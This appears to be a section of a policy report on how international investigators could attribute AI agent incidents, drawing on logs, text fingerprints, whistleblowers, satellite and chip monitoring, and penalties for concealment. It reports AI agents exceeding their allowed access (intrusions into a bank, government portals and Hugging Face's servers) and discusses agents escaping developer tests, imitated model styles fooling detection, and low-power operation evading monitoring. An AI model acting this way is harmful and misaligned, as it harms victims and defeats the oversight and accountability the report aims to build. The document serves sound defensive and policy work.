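Outsiders have already used some of this evidence. Four researchers traced edits on DseWiki to thousands of OpenAI's agents, and a forensics firm found that the agents had been active on 55 government and institutional websites. Neither inquiry could show what OpenAI's staff knew.

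Investigators can also narrow down the source of an attack by comparing several victims, as the ruthenium scientists did by comparing several air stations. Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts, and any unrelated account has a 1% chance of being active during a given hour. About 10,000 unrelated accounts would be active during the hour of an intrusion at one bank. About 100 of those would also be active during a second intrusion at another bank, and about one would be active during a third as well. Real customers are less random than this, since some are active all day, but comparing times can still greatly shorten the list of suspects. Ireland could order a cloud company on its territory to make the comparison even if Washington refused to help.

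Network operators' records are harder to piece together. If the agent passed its traffic through computers in four countries, each operator may see only one step, and the investigation could stop at the first operator that had deleted its records. The body should therefore arrange in advance for operators and incident response teams to share these records quickly. The European laboratories already had an informal network of this kind, with members in 22 countries, and did not have to negotiate terms after the Milan alert.

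### Text and code as fingerprints

An agent may leave scripts, notes or messages on a victim's machines. If investigators suspect an open model, they can download it and calculate how likely it would be to produce the recovered text. They usually can't do this for a closed model, because the calculation requires the model's output probabilities, which the developer may not provide. They can still use the closed model as ordinary customers, ask it similar questions and compare the style of its answers with the recovered text, but this is much weaker evidence.

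Imitation can make a good style test misleading. Suppose one company's model carries out 100 of every 1,000 attacks. The test correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, or 45, so two-thirds of the flagged attacks involve the company's model. Now suppose that 300 of the other 900 attacks imitate the model's style, and all of them fool the test. The test then wrongly flags 330 attacks (the 300 imitations and 5% of the remaining 600), and only 21% of the flagged attacks involve the company's model.

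Investigators should therefore use style to decide where to look, not as the basis for an accusation. An access key that only one company could have issued is better evidence, although somebody may have stolen it. The server name that Hugging Face found was similarly useful because OpenAI could check it against its own systems.

### Employees who come forward

Employees can provide information that outside records almost never contain, such as that managers ignored an alert. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, considers whistleblowers especially valuable to international verification because they know things that foreign inspectors cannot otherwise learn. It expects whistleblowers to come forward because states would adopt such a treaty only when concern about AI was widespread. This seems plausible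 for employees of a company in San Francisco, but much less so for employees who could go to prison for revealing a state secret.

The draft also notes that many people work around a data centre, including hardware suppliers and cooling technicians. They could confirm that a site was running, but would probably know nothing about an agent's instructions.

Investigators still need to check an insider's account. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American secretary of state repeated his claims to the Security Council in February 2003. No such laboratories existed, and he later admitted that he had lied. Investigators should ask what the witness saw personally and look for details that match records the witness could not have seen.

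Existing whistleblower protections may not cover someone who reports to an international body. California's 2025 law on frontier models protects certain safety staff when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not list international bodies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels for whistleblowers, including anonymous ones. A treaty should also require members to extend their protection against dismissal and lawsuits to people who use those channels.

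The body could expose a source by accident. If it asks a company for one particular message, managers may work out who leaked it. The body should instead request a whole category, such as every alert that three teams received in June, and keep the witness's name out of the file it shares with governments.

### Satellite images, electricity and chips

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about finding secret data centres or prohibited training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, and information from companies that supply data centre equipment, to find hidden sites. A data centre's power use may also show whether it is developing models or running them for customers. The report says that underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites would be hard to find.

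*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates financial intelligence, such as following purchases of chips and other components, as highly feasible within a year. It also suggests tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking, but an incident body should probably avoid that because people who feel watched are less likely to come forward.

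None of these methods would detect the theft from the Barbadian bank. If the agents used 500 chips, each needing 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the chips would draw 0.75 megawatts. That is less than 1% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre, too little to distinguish from ordinary variations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* similarly argues that prohibited research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips.

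Physical monitoring is more useful for checking what a company or government claims afterwards. If a developer said it had shut down an entire data centre, infrared images of a building still giving off heat would contradict that claim. Chip purchases that exceeded the company's declared inventory would give investigators a reason to ask about other sites. But a cold building would not prove that the agent had stopped, since a copy could be running elsewhere.

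### Intelligence supplied by governments

A government that has intercepted another government's messages might know whether somebody ordered an attack, which is hard to learn any other way. But it may hide how it obtained the intelligence, or share only the parts that suit it.

In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, found that they were not authentic, and told the Security Council in March. An AI body should insist on the same freedom to test the evidence it receives. Investigators can use a government's tip to decide where to look, but should not count it towards the finding if the government won't let them examine the original evidence.

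Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, allowed each side to monitor the other by satellite and similar means, and banned interference with that monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* traces the practice from SALT I, signed in 1972, to New START. An AI treaty could follow this precedent by banning interference with outside monitoring of data centres, although states are unlikely to legalise hacking each other's computers for this purpose.

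### How investigators could blame the wrong state

Attackers planted false clues well before they had AI agents. Malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it resembled tools used by North Korean hackers. Researchers found that somebody had forged the resemblance, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

Investigators could correctly identify the AI model used in an incident and still blame the wrong government. A Russian or Iranian agency could open an account with an American developer under a false name, and every technical record would correctly identify the model as American. A model's nationality is therefore very weak evidence of who is using it, especially if the model is open. Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the attack on its servers.

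An intrusion into a Chinese power grid by an agent running an American model would have at least four possible explanations:

- the American government ordered it
- the agent escaped from a developer's test
- a customer gave the agent the task or let it wander
- another state used the model so that suspicion would fall on Washington.

As with the bank, the victim's records could look the same in every case. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, told Channel 4 News in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* that low trust between the two countries makes this more dangerous, because people would not know whether a model had failed or someone had acted deliberately.

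### What one power could show the other

Christopher LaRoche asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that an attack was not deliberate. Neither could prove that no secret order existed, but each could disclose information that a real attacker would want to hide. For example, Washington could tell Beijing about two other Chinese systems that the AI agent had entered undetected, and about the software flaws it had used. Washington could also arrange for the developer to stop the agent at an agreed minute while Chinese engineers watched the traffic end.

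Later the government could supply the agent's instructions and log, along with hashes that the developer had deposited elsewhere before the incident. A third country could check whether they matched the Chinese records. A match would be fairly persuasive evidence that the agent had escaped from a test, but less persuasive if the government had given the agent an innocent-looking task close to its real target.

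Governments might have to respond long before such evidence was ready. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese specialists warn that an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University, proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they don't use the phrase for different levels of autonomy.

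A hotline could make matters worse if the first answer were wrong. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. Had a foreign government asked on the second day, Washington could have denied American involvement in good faith and then looked dishonest a week later. A safer first message would state what the government had checked, what it did not yet know, and what it was doing to stop the activity. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create could start with a standard form for that message.

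### What can follow a refusal

Publishing a refusal is the quickest response and needs no vote. The European regulators did this in July 2018, after Russia failed to agree to on-site measurements. Publication did not get them into Mayak, but it showed readers which question remained open. Publication may work better when new evidence keeps arriving, as Tanzania's reversal over Marburg disease suggests. The body should publish its request along with the refusal, so that others can judge whether the request was reasonable.

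An adverse inference goes further, because it treats the refusal as evidence against whoever refused. In a 1949 case over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted that a victim state often cannot get direct proof from another state's territory. It allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence left no reasonable doubt. But it held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines. When Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the court drew no adverse inference from the refusal.

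A refusal to cooperate is weaker evidence the more often innocent developers would also refuse. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a developer's agent robbed the bank. If 90% of developers whose agent was responsible would refuse to show their logs, but so would 60% of innocent developers, a refusal raises the chance only to 60%. If investigators offered a way to protect secrets, and only 10% of innocent developers still refused while the other rate stayed at 90%, a refusal would raise the chance to 90%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate another benefit of managed access, which is that a refusal becomes stronger evidence once developers no longer have the best innocent reason to refuse.

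The American and Chinese vetoes rule out Security Council sanctions against either country, but a referral could still give Barbados a public hearing. The Council needs nine votes to put a subject on its agenda, and no member can veto that decision. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also held a debate after each veto. North Korea and Syria, which had no veto of their own, resisted inspectors for years after they were referred to the Council, so the body should not delay its other measures until the Council acts.

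Restricting market access could hurt a company much more. A group of countries could go further than Macron's proposed entry condition and suspend sales of a model whose developer refused to supply a log. This would be unfair if the company wanted to comply but its government forbade it. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

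Pressure through computing supply is even more uneven. The United States can withhold advanced chips from other countries, but few countries could do the same to it. China already faces American export controls, so a threat to impose them would have less effect. Buyers may also evade these controls, and The Straits Times reports scrutiny of alleged smuggling of top-end chips into China. A cloud company's threat to suspend one customer's account is more modest, but it could work within hours and without a treaty.

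### Would pressure make states hide incidents?

Governments and companies have good reason to fear that honest reporting will hurt them. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being open. Another government in that position might wait until it is more certain before reporting.

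Uber learned in 2016 that data about 57 million people had been stolen, and it concealed the theft for roughly a year. American regulators were already investigating an earlier breach at the company, which gave it more reason to keep quiet. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing that investigation. The case supports the objection, but it also shows why concealment needs its own penalty.

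Experience in aviation suggests that leniency can help. Since the 1970s, American pilots have usually been able to avoid a penalty by reporting their own mistakes to a NASA-run system within ten days. The system has received well over a million reports. However, the protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot's lapse is far less embarrassing to a government than an attack by one of its leading companies.

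Fear of punishment does not explain every failure to disclose an incident. Russia faced only requests for information about the ruthenium cloud, with no threat of sanctions, and still denied being the source. OpenAI told Australia in September 2026 about the June access to the country's Medicare portal, but according to Channel 4 News, the company did not discover the access until August. If so, fear of punishment can explain at most the last few weeks of the delay.

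Refusing to answer or answering falsely should carry a heavier penalty than the incident itself. How much heavier depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company $100 million in lost business and compensation. If the company hides the incident and is caught, it pays the same $100 million plus a penalty for hiding it. For admitting the incident to be cheaper on average, that penalty would have to exceed $400 million if the chance of discovery were 20%, but only $25 million if it were 80%. Better evidence from outside the home state would raise the chance of discovery and so let the body rely on smaller penalties, which governments are more likely to accept and enforce.
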